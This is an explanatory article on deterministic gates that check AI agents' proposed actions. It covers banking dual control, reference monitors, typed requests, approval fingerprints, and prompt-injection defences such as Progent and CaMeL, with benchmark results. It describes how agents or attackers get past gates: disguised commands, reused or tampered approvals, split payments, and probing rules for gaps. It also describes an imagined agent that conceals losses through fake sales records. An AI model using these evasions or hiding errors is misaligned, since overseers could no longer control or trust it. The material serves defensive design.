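# When a simple rule-based checker can safely approve actions proposed by a capable AI

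## Dual control and the idea of a simple checker

A rule-based checker for an AI agent is a small program that approves or refuses the actions the agent wants to take. An AI agent is a system, usually running on a large language model, that can take actions such as running commands, sending messages, placing orders and moving money. Companies put a checker between the agent and the outside world for much the same reason that a bank has one employee prepare a transfer and another release it. Accountants have long practised this division, and since the 1970s computer scientists have studied what makes the releasing party reliable. The AI version differs in that the agent preparing the transaction may be far more capable than the checker approving it.

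Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices. The agent reads an invoice from a paper supplier and proposes a payment of £4,800. A short program then checks that the payee is on the list of approved suppliers with the same account number, that the amount is under the £5,000 limit for a single payment, and that the stationery budget still has at least £4,800 left. If all three checks pass, the program releases the payment; otherwise it refuses.

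The agent here is the *proposer*, which puts forward actions. (In a bank, the proposer may be a person.) The short program is the *checker*, which approves or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input. The written rules are the *policy*. The checker sits at the *gate*, the point every action must pass before it takes effect. If the agent can also pay with a company card saved in a browser, the company has no gate for payments, however good its three tests are.

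A checker can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* occurs when it allows an action it should have stopped, such as paying a listed supplier for paper that never arrived, because no test concerns delivery. A *false refusal* occurs when it stops an acceptable action, such as paying a supplier who changed banks last week and whose old account is still on the list. The supplier will soon complain about the refusal, but the false approval may never draw a complaint.

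### The four duties

In banking, *dual control*, also called maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, requires two parties to act before a sensitive operation goes through. It is part of a wider practice, *segregation of duties*, which divides a transaction into authorisation, execution, record-keeping and reconciliation so that no one party controls all of it. Authorisation is the decision to allow the transaction. Execution is carrying it out, which generally requires holding the asset, so auditors often call this duty custody. Record-keeping enters the transaction in the books, and reconciliation later compares the books with something outside them, such as a bank statement.

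The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, a guide for government bodies, illustrates the division of duties with a bank deposit. An employee named Robert handles the cash but cannot change the ledger or move funds between accounts. The three colleagues who do the other jobs have no access to customers' payments. If Robert pockets £200, he can hide the theft only if he also does one of the other jobs, because the ledger still shows the money and the colleague who checks the deposit will find the gap.

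Segregation of duties is mainly meant to prevent people from hiding what they have done. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor writes in *Segregation of Duties* (2025) that nobody should be in a position "to commit an irregularity and cover it up". The University of Northern Iowa's audit guidance, *Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, applies the same test to honest errors as well as fraud. This matters for AI agents because an agent can pay the wrong account and then record the payment as correct without any bad intent. Under segregated duties, one person alone can still do something wrong, but can't easily both complete the wrong transaction and hide it.

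In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warns that segregating duties reduces the risk of managers overriding controls but cannot remove it, because two or more employees may collude. GAO also applies the principle to software. It recommends having different people design, test and install a system, or separating the people who process transactions from those who manage the databases. In the supplier payment example, anyone who can edit the list of approved suppliers has part of the power to approve payments. If the agent can edit the list, it both proposes payments and helps to approve them.

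In GAO's terms, a gate is a preventive control because it acts before the money moves, while reconciliation is a detective control because it finds the problem afterwards. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient, and to add detective controls where a risk needs both. Bank supervisors have a wider reason to care about internal controls, which the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), still in force, ties to the stability of the financial system as a whole.

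### How computing took up the idea

Computer scientists borrowed dual control almost unchanged. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including separation of privilege, the principle that a lock should need two keys where feasible. Different programs, organisations or people can then hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. The benefit depends on keeping the keys apart, because two keys kept together are as easy to steal as one.

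Twelve years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney added the rest of the accountant's method. They argued that computer security research had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected integrity, meaning the correctness of records, which businesses needed more. Their paper prompted a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the parts of their proposed policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

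Users can change protected records only through well-formed transactions, which are fixed procedures that take the records from one consistent state to another. The model is double-entry bookkeeping, in which a payment that lowers the cash account must change a second account by the same amount. The system stores permissions as triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the records on which that user may run it. The person who certifies that a procedure is correct may not also run it. Separation of duties can also depend on what a person has already done. A clerk may prepare vouchers on one occasion and issue cheques on another, but may never issue a cheque against his or her own voucher. An agent that can only fill in the payee and amount on a payment form works under much the same discipline, unlike an agent with a login to the bank's website.

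The gate itself has an older theory. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force faced a problem that resembles the present one: people with different security clearances shared one computer, many of them could write programs for it, and any of them might be hostile. The panel's answer, as Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes it, was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. Anderson attached three requirements to any working version:

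- Every attempt must pass through it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
- Nobody can tamper with it. A monitor that an attacker can alter offers no protection.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

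In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson tightened the size requirement by taking "small enough" to mean that someone can prove the mechanism correct.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so not every access attempt passed through the monitor. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

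Those break-ins help explain why size matters so much. Anderson put little faith in hiring experts to attack a system, because if they fail, the owner learns only that these experts failed. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that ordinary users do not try forbidden actions, so a mistake that allows one can go unnoticed through years of normal work. People have to find such mistakes by reading the code line by line, which they can do only if there is not much of it.

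The panel was more hopeful about narrow systems. It thought that even the machines of 1972 could support a secure system for database queries, provided that users could do nothing except submit queries and that trustworthy people had built the underlying software. Most of that safety comes from limiting what users can request. Anyone deploying an AI agent can likewise gain safety by limiting what the agent can request. Checking supplier payments, for example, is far easier than checking arbitrary computer commands.

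### Why simple and deterministic, and at what price

A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so an auditor can reproduce last year's decisions by rerunning the payments with the policy, supplier list and budgets that applied at the time. The agent also can't change a decision by attaching an argument, such as an explanation of why the supplier will go bankrupt by Friday, unless a rule uses that text as input.

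Language models behave quite differently when they do the approving. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation and had each judge 150 cases five times. The models ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from their answers, but repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and one treated "please execute this" as the approval it was meant to ask for.

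Jing then built a gate outside the model, with separate components to draft actions, judge them, carry them out and audit the log. The whole layer consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, which one person could read in a day or two. On a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded with no gate and 7.7% with the full system, which also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Part of this protection came from the operating-system sandbox, which limits what a running program can access regardless of the gate's decision. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks succeeded.

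Jing wrote both the gate and the benchmark, so these rates may not carry over to another company's agents. The models also had only a general instruction, and a reviewing model given a detailed policy might do better. But the experiment is good evidence that an instruction in a prompt is not a substitute for a gate.

Simple rules can also be designed to err on the side of safety. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which somebody notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things usually lets through something that should have been refused, and this may go unnoticed.

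The drawback is that the checker works only from its rules and inputs. When it approves the £4,800 payment, this means only that the payee was on the list, the amount was under the limit and the budget had room. A person in accounts might remember that the supplier's warehouse burned down last month, but the program cannot use that fact unless somebody wrote a rule for it and supplied the data. Anderson's requirements do not help here, because a monitor can meet all three while enforcing a bad list.

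Agents make the rules harder to write because users specify a goal and leave the steps open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant preparing a report from approved records. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another party. Permission to read the records does not determine whether the assistant may send them. Whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the second option and require a check before the assistant can use it.

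### Rogue traders and AI agents

Banks have already lost money to capable insiders who exploited gaps between controls. McCallum, in an essay that O'Reilly republished, argues that companies deploying AI agents risk the same kind of loss. A rogue trader loses money, hides the loss, and places new trades to win it back, but loses more, until the losses are too big to hide, as happened at Barings. An agent with wide powers and little oversight could do something similar. McCallum imagines one that keeps recording fake sales orders until someone checks the records against real sales, either for a budget review or because an investor makes enquiries.

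The remedies also come from the trading floor. They include narrower authority, separated duties, and human approval once the agent places more than ten orders in an hour. Banks make traders take holidays because frauds tend to surface while the trader is away, and McCallum similarly suggests replacing the agent with a fresh one from time to time.

The argument requires only that one party both acts and reports on its own actions, and that errors can build up between inspections. The agent need not be greedy or want anything. This seems right, but the argument is still an analogy, and McCallum gives no example of an agent that accumulated hidden losses over months. The real incidents in the essay, deleted emails and a wiped production database, became known immediately.

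The comparison is weaker on the checker's side. A bank's checker is a person, who may take a bribe, fear the boss or approve things carelessly. A fixed program has no motives, so it can't collude in GAO's sense. But a human checker's motives can also protect against fraud and error. A clerk who could lose her job over a bad payment has a reason to look twice at something odd that breaks no rule, and a fraudster takes a risk by approaching her. A proposer facing a program takes no such risk and needs only an action that the rules happen to allow.

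The maker and checker in a bank are also roughly equal, with similar training and the same working hours. An agent may understand the payment system better than the people who wrote the policy, and it can submit more proposals in a minute than a trader enters in a week. Determinism helps the agent, because each refusal gives it reliable information about what the rules forbid, and a gap that works once will work again until someone changes the policy or the data behind it. Jing's benchmark includes fifteen families of evasion that exploit such gaps, many as simple as writing the path to a protected file in a different notation.

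How strongly an approval indicates that an action is safe therefore depends on the proposer, even when the rules stay the same. Suppose a checker wrongly passes one bad proposal in ten and wrongly refuses one good proposal in ten. Of 10,000 proposals from a careful proposer, perhaps 100 are bad. The checker passes 10 of those and 8,910 of the good ones, so about one approved action in 900 is bad. If half of the 10,000 are bad, it passes 500 bad and 4,500 good, so one approved action in ten is bad. If the proposer also searches for bad actions the rules will pass and submits no other bad ones, the share rises further, because the checker then passes all of the bad proposals instead of one in ten. Before relying on such a checker, a company needs to know under what conditions the checker's approval is good evidence that an action is safe.

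## How a gate decides on one proposed action

Suppose the agent in the stationery example has read an invoice and is about to pay it. A language model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. It sends a request, known as a *tool call*, that names the action and has a labelled slot for each detail, such as `pay(payee, account, amount, invoice)`. Another program carries out the request. The gate belongs between the tool call and that program.

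*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to install a gate. A developer can build the check into the agent's own software, or a user can route the agent's traffic through a separate server that checks it. The server requires no changes to the agent, but it misses calls to tools inside the agent if those calls don't pass through it. Zhou and Zhang point out that one call can also set off effects in other tools, agents and services, so whoever installs the gate has to trace what each call can change.

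After the gate intercepts a request, the checker looks up the facts its rules mention and applies the rules. It then approves the request, refuses it or escalates it to a person. If it approves, an *executor* confirms that the action about to run is the approved one and then runs it. Finally, the system logs the request, the decision and the result.

### A payment policy at work

This policy for stationery payments adds an invoice check to the earlier version and sends large payments to a manager instead of refusing them.

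```
REQUEST: pay(payee, account, amount, invoice)

Rule 1: payee is on the approved list with this account
        if not, REFUSE
Rule 2: invoice is unpaid, from this payee, for this amount
        if not, REFUSE
Rule 3: amount is above zero and within the remaining budget
        if not, REFUSE
Rule 4: amount is £5,000 or less
        if not, ESCALATE to the finance manager
Rule 5: rules 1 to 4 all hold
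        APPROVE

Any other request, or any error during the check: REFUSE
```

The agent proposes to pay Northgate Paper £4,800 for invoice 1187, into the account ending 0092. The checker finds the same account on the approved list, an unpaid Northgate invoice for £4,800, and £6,150 left in the budget. The payment satisfies rules 1 to 4, so the checker approves it, and the budget falls to £1,350.

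A week later the agent proposes to pay Northgate £1,200 for invoice 1203, this time into an account ending 5518. The invoice matches and the budget is large enough, but the approved list still has the account ending 0092, so the checker refuses the payment under Rule 1. Northgate may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the new number. The checker can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody in accounts has to phone Northgate to find out.

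Rule 3 requires an amount above zero because a negative amount, such as minus £900, is within any budget. If two £4,000 requests arrive together, the checker could approve both because each is within the £6,150 available, even though their total is not. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids this by deducting from the budget before the action runs, in a single step that another request can't interrupt.

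The last line covers cases the policy's author did not foresee. Progent first applies the rules that forbid a call, then the rules that allow one, and likewise blocks the call if nothing matches. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) does the opposite for errors and lets the action go ahead if one of its checks crashes. That is reasonable in an experiment, where a bug in a check would otherwise spoil the results, but in a payment system a crash would let payments through unchecked. Refusing on error is also hard to build reliably. When Jing deliberately broke parts of a gate, for example by corrupting the policy file, it failed safely 87.5% of the time.

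Escalation also needs a default outcome. In Jing's gate, a request that nobody answers within a fixed time counts as refused. Otherwise, an agent working overnight could get an action approved by waiting.

When a gate refuses an action, it should usually give the agent some information so that the agent can try an acceptable alternative. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) returns a short message from a fixed set, with a reason code and a hint, such as saving a draft for approval. On 50 test tasks under attack, these messages raised the agent's completion rate from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without them. A detailed explanation also helps a hostile proposer work out the rules, which is a good reason to keep the messages short and fixed.

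The checks take little time. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of decisions on an idle machine, and Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds on average. A language model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, so a company can check every action without adding much delay.

### Why the request should be typed

In a *typed* request, each slot accepts only one kind of value, such as a number or an identifier from a list. Rule 4 can compare the amount with £5,000 because the amount is a number in a known slot.

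The agent could instead send the same proposal as a sentence: "Settle up with Northgate, same account as last time." To apply Rule 1, the checker would first have to work out which account the agent meant. That would take a language model or something close to one, so the checker would no longer be simple or predictable.

Operating system commands are more precise than sentences but still hard to judge from their text. The same command can be written in many ways, and its effect can depend on the folder it runs in or on settings elsewhere on the machine. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues add in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) that lists of permitted commands and file paths are too coarse for rules that depend on context. They have the agent write its actions as code in a typed programming language, whose compiler rejects any program that uses a permission the agent doesn't hold.

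Jing tested one gate that read command text and another that accepted only typed requests, each naming one operation from a fixed list. Disguised dangerous actions got past the first gate in 43.6% of 117 cases and past the second in 22.2% of 18 cases. This is only weak evidence in favour of typed requests, because most of the disguised cases were commands that the second gate could not accept at all. Excluding those commands is itself an advantage, although some of the agent's legitimate work may also have no typed equivalent.

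A typed tool can still accept arbitrary text. The only argument to `run(command)` can be any text, so its checker has the same problem as before. Even a well-designed payment request may include a free-text reference that the payee will read. If no rule covers the reference, the agent can put confidential information in it and still get approval.

### Approving exactly what runs

An approval means little if the action can change afterwards. The agent might revise the amount, or another program might overwrite a file that the approved command will run. Ma and Schmid's design ties each approval to one exact request:

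1. The agent proposes an action and its details. A trusted gateway adds the caller's identity and the session, so the agent cannot choose these for itself.
2. The gateway writes all the fields in a fixed order and format and computes a fingerprint of the result, *h* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, Canon(*ρ*)). Here *ρ* is the complete request, Canon puts it into the fixed format, and *k* is a secret key that the agent does not have.
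3. The checker applies the policy and issues an approval that contains *h* and carries its own authentication code.
4. The executor, which alone can call the bank, computes *h* again from the request it is about to run. It proceeds only if the fingerprints match, the approval is recent and nobody has used it before.

If the Northgate payment changes from £4,800 to £4,801 after approval, *h* also changes and the executor rejects the payment. Ma and Schmid prove that an agent, even one fully controlled by an attacker, can get an unapproved action through only by forging an authentication code or finding two different requests with the same fingerprint. With present cryptography, the chance of either is negligible.

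Two of the proof's assumptions are easy to get wrong. Every route to the bank must go through the executor, and the fingerprint must cover everything that affects the outcome. If a request refers to "the current version of invoice 1187", somebody can edit the invoice without changing the fingerprint, so the request needs to include a version number.

Ma and Schmid also tested the design directly, and it refused all 25 improper attempts to use the executor and accepted all four proper ones. In a separate payment test, it blocked four unauthorised payments and allowed the legitimate one. All five went through when the protection was off.

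Each approval must also work only once. If the executor accepts the Northgate approval twice, Northgate receives £9,600. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that gets no confirmation from the bank may sensibly try again. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem, which the time limit deals with, where an approval outlasts the conditions that justified it. For example, Northgate might leave the approved list while its payment waits in a queue.

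Jing added file checks and single-use approvals only after tests showed they were needed. At first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. When the executor began checking the file's exact contents, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering cases, up from 61.3%. A later version still accepted used approvals and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, while single-use approvals blocked every attempt. In Jing's system, the executor itself records that an approval has been used, so a failure in a later step can't make it valid again.

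That record is part of the log, so the gate uses the log to make decisions, and auditors use it as a history. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The log also slowed the gate down as it grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to under one millisecond by starting the search from the newest entry.

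### What Jing's gate stopped

Jing's benchmark contains 313 cases: 54 normal operations, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 dangerous ones in disguise, 31 that tamper with approvals and 32 in which something is already broken. Jing finalized the cases before testing and ran them on eight versions of the system, from no gate to the complete design. The main attack figures come from the 117 disguised cases that could run on the test machine.

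Simple rules applied to the command text reduced the rate of successful attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. The full gate reduced it to 30.8%, and adding the sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The last of these three comparisons is the clearest because the two versions differ only in the sandbox. The gate's rules therefore missed nearly a third of the disguised attacks, and the sandbox, a separate barrier, stopped most of those.

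The sandbox also caused the complete system to refuse six of 54 normal operations (11.1%). The gate itself refused none. The gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders the agent could write to, so the gate approved some actions that the sandbox then blocked. A company could avoid many of these refusals by keeping the two lists the same.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, but none of those five had succeeded in the simulation. The simulation's overall rate may therefore be about right, but it is a poor guide to which attacks will work.

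The three models told to seek approval permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, but this figure counts every request for confirmation as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. The rate might be much lower if a person answered the requests. Jing scored the gate by the same rule, so the rule gave the gate no advantage. On the disguised cases, the best of the three models permitted 89.8%, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all of them.

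Testing exposed four defects in Jing's system that design review had missed. Three were the approvals that did not cover the file, the approvals that worked twice, and the loss of log entries. The fourth was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like strictness in the overall results. A company that tests only attacks would count this error as good security. It needs to test legitimate requests too, and to run attacks through to the end instead of stopping at the gate's decision.

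The benchmark starts with an action already proposed, so it doesn't measure how often a real agent would propose one of these actions or whether the agent can finish its job after a refusal. Jing tested on a single Windows machine with one agent at a time.

### When a gate helps the agent do its job

Reddy and colleagues measured whether the agent completes the task, which Jing's benchmark does not. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers who want to change or cancel flights. The agent has a written policy, but the booking tools do not enforce it. If the agent asks to cancel a non-refundable reservation, the tool cancels it and reports no error. The benchmark compares the final booking records with the correct ones.

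Without gates, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted each of 50 tasks five times and succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 attempts. In 78% of its failures, the records were wrong but no tool had reported an error, so neither the agent nor its operator had any sign of the problem.

Reddy and colleagues then added four short checks that read the booking records before each change. One refuses cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The others check baggage changes, stop the agent from changing the number of passengers, and require it to read a record before altering it. The success rate rose to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

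The checks helped because a forbidden cancellation spoils the booking records and makes the task fail. Refusing it keeps the records intact, and the explanation sent with the refusal gives the agent a chance to do something else. Reddy and colleagues did not separate the effects of the refusal and the explanation, so part of the gain may come from the explanation.

Most of the gain came from the cancellation check, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Of the baggage check's 42 refusals, 40 blocked a change that the correct solution required. Both checks are deterministic and came from the same written policy, so neither property guarantees a good rule. A company has to compare each rule's refusals with what should have happened.

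The gates did not help everywhere:

- In the retail part of the benchmark, the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8% on a small set of tasks, a difference that could be chance, though an error in the gates did block some valid retries.
- On BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software functions, the gate never refused anything in 200 tasks. The model's mistakes there were of other kinds.
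- On one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and never found an acceptable plan.
- With the stronger GPT-5.2, overall success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the model did worse on three tasks where the gates had stepped in. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test.

A gate is thus most useful where the tools carry out any request and the records contain enough information to decide whether an action is allowed. The airline tasks meet both conditions. They leave out rules that require judgement, such as whether a customer's reason for cancelling is good enough, and they do not test attacks that plant instructions in the text the agent reads. Reddy and colleagues also tested their checks on the tasks they had been studying, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

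### Progent, CaMeL and their successors

Most research on gates for agents is about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or other text that the agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the material contains such instructions. Two designs from 2025, Progent and CaMeL, became common points of comparison.

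Progent uses a policy made of rules much like those in the payment example. Since nobody can write a new policy by hand for every task, a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. If the request is to summarise last week's email, the policy may allow the agent to read email but not send any.

The agent sometimes learns partway through a task that it needs another tool, so the model can propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old one forbids. An attacker who misleads the model can therefore make it propose a broader policy, but that policy needs approval before it takes effect.

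In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every broader policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy changes needed approval. The weak point is that a model writes the rules and may write a different policy for the same task each time, even though the checker applies any given policy consistently.

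CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, changes how the agent plans. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Text planted in the untrusted material can therefore change a value in the plan but can't add a step.

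Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as small functions that return a yes or no with a reason. In the payment example, a policy could refuse any account number that came from an email, even if the number looked normal. An ordinary checker that receives only the number cannot apply this rule.

Ma and Schmid ran both systems on the same AgentDojo tasks as SecureClaw, with 629 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones:

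| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL was the safest of the three systems and by far the most costly. But Ma and Schmid adapted the other two to their own test software and ran their main tests on GPT-4o-mini. Using a weak model probably puts CaMeL at a disadvantage, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the cost of their extended version of CaMeL generally fell as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which some attacks succeeded with the policies off and none succeeded with them on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with them on.

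Later work extended these designs to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole group, because the record of where a value came from can get lost when one agent passes work to another. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded once the agents sent trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. None of these tests used policies, so the figures measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

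AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which seriously limits it as a test of all these systems. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that defences often look much better against these fixed attacks than against attacks that adapt to the defence, although Progent held up well in the paper's test with GPT-4o-mini. ASB also misses some weaknesses. In Ma and Schmid's tests, another gate, Faramesh, stopped every attack on ASB but let 22.9% succeed on AgentDojo, so a perfect score on one benchmark is little evidence of a good score on the other.

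Both benchmarks also combine whether the model falls for an attack with whether the gate stops the action that follows, so a gate can score well because the model rarely proposes anything bad. Muruaga separated the two by inserting the harmful tool call directly, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. Without the gate, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send out private data on AgentDojo succeeded, depending on the type of task, and with it none did. The gate stopped most, but not all, attempts to manipulate data, reducing their success rate from 90.5% to 12.1%. It also lowered task completion by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another, across 949 AgentDojo runs that each paired a task with a planted instruction. Inserting the harmful call directly is the more informative test for a checker that has to work with a more capable proposer, because the result does not depend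 on the proposer behaving well.

The four attacks that beat SecureClaw on AgentDojo all used actions that its policy allowed. Three of these actions went to the wrong person or lacked a check on the context, and one changed the wrong item in a workspace. The attacks didn't break any part of SecureClaw. The executor ran exactly what the checker had approved, but the policy had no rule for telling the right recipient or item from the wrong one.

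## What fixed rules can and cannot express

A company can close many gaps in a policy by adding a rule, such as one that lets the agent send messages only to people the user has named. But a checker can't enforce some requirements, however carefully they are worded, because it can use only past and current proposed actions and whatever records it can look up. Those requirements depend on other facts, such as what the agent will do next month or what it would have done if a secret had been different.

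### Rules that break at a definite moment

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies the rules a checker can enforce by watching a program's steps one at a time and stopping the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a checker sees only one run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. The checker can't look ahead, and the program may stop at any step, so the rule can't let later steps make up for an earlier violation. The checker also has to act at some point, so every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

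Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. If *P* is the set of acceptable runs, *σ* is any run and *σ*[..*i*] is its first *i* steps, then *P* is a safety property when

*σ* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation *τ*, *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P*.

Schneider proved that a checker of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Every run that violates a safety property reaches a point after which nothing can undo the violation.

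"Never pay an unlisted supplier" is a safety property. The violation happens when the payment goes out, and later good conduct can't undo it. "Eventually pay every invoice" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. A checker can never establish that this requirement has been violated, because an agent that has left an invoice unpaid for a year may still pay it tomorrow. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A checker can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

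A deadline only partly solves the problem. "Pay every invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, because a violation is visible on day 31. But the checker can't enforce it, because refusing actions doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a guarantee that nobody waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource. If the guarantee counts program steps instead of seconds, a checker can enforce it by stopping the program from taking more steps. For a real deadline, the most a checker can do is warn somebody beforehand, for example on day 25.

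Schneider also notes that refusing additional actions never breaks a safety property. Even a checker that refuses everything satisfies any sensible set of safety rules.

### Small payments that add up

A safety property can depend on everything that has happened so far. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The checker starts in a state where it allows both actions. The first file read moves it to a second state, where it blocks sending. The checker needs one bit of memory to track its state. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin and colleagues, 2012) also classifies access rules based on history as safety properties.

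To enforce a daily payment limit, the checker must keep a running total of the payments it has approved that day. Suppose a policy caps each payment at £10,000 and each day's total at £25,000, and the agent proposes three payments of £9,000 on the same day. Each payment is under the £10,000 cap, but the third would bring the day's total to £27,000, which is over the limit.

| Payment | Day's total if approved | Checker without memory | Stateful checker |
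|---|---|---|---|
| First, £9,000 | £9,000 | Approves | Approves |
| Second, £9,000 | £18,000 | Approves | Approves |
| Third, £9,000 | £27,000 | Approves | Refuses |

The checker without memory can apply only the £10,000 cap, because the daily cap depends on other payments. The stateful checker keeps a running total *T* of the day's payments. It approves a payment of amount *a* if *a* ≤ 10,000 and *T* + *a* ≤ 25,000, and then adds *a* to *T*. An agent can split a payment without planning to evade the rules. If the checker refuses a single payment of £27,000, three payments of £9,000 are an obvious next attempt.

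The stateful rule also has a gap if *T* resets to zero at midnight. The agent can make two £9,000 payments at 11:55 p.m. and two more at 12:05 a.m., sending £36,000 in ten minutes. Using a total over the previous 24 hours closes this gap, but the checker then has to store the time and amount of each recent payment.

The gap is larger when the relevant total includes payments that the checker has no record of. Suppose two agents pay from two accounts, and each account has its own checker that limits its payments to £25,000 a day. If each agent pays the same supplier £18,000 on the same day, both checkers correctly approve the payments, and the company pays out £36,000. Schneider showed that several checkers running together enforce all of their separate rules at once. But these rules limit each account separately, so together they guarantee only that the company pays out at most £50,000 a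 day from two accounts, or £250,000 from ten.

The company can have all its checkers deduct each payment from one shared total before the payment runs. Every payment then depends on that shared record being available and correct. Alternatively, the company can divide the limit in advance and give each of the two accounts £12,500. This needs no communication, but it stops one agent from making a second £9,000 payment even if the other spends nothing that day. Neither arrangement covers money that leaves through a subsidiary or a company card outside the scheme. Similarly, an owner who controls three suppliers on the approved list can receive three times a per-supplier limit, unless the checker has a record of who owns them.

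### Holding actions back or adding new ones

Schneider's checkers can only let an action through or stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action. They call these monitors *edit automata* and prove that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

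Suppose a rule requires every transfer between two company accounts to have a matching entry in the ledger. A transfer alone breaks the rule, but a later matching entry would fix that, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can hold the transfer back while telling the agent that it went through. When the agent submits the matching entry, the automaton releases both. Without that entry, the transfer never happens. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

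The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far is acceptable. The rule must also be computable and accept a run in which nothing happens. Renewal properties include every safety property and some others, such as a rule that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit.

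A monitor still cannot enforce "eventually pay every invoice" in general. If the agent pays each invoice before accepting the next, the monitor can treat each acceptance and payment as one transaction. But suppose the agent accepts the second invoice before paying the first, the third before paying the second, and so on. The agent eventually pays every invoice, yet at least one accepted invoice is always unpaid, so a monitor that waits until all are paid would hold back every action forever. Ligatti and colleagues show this with resources that a program opens and must later close.

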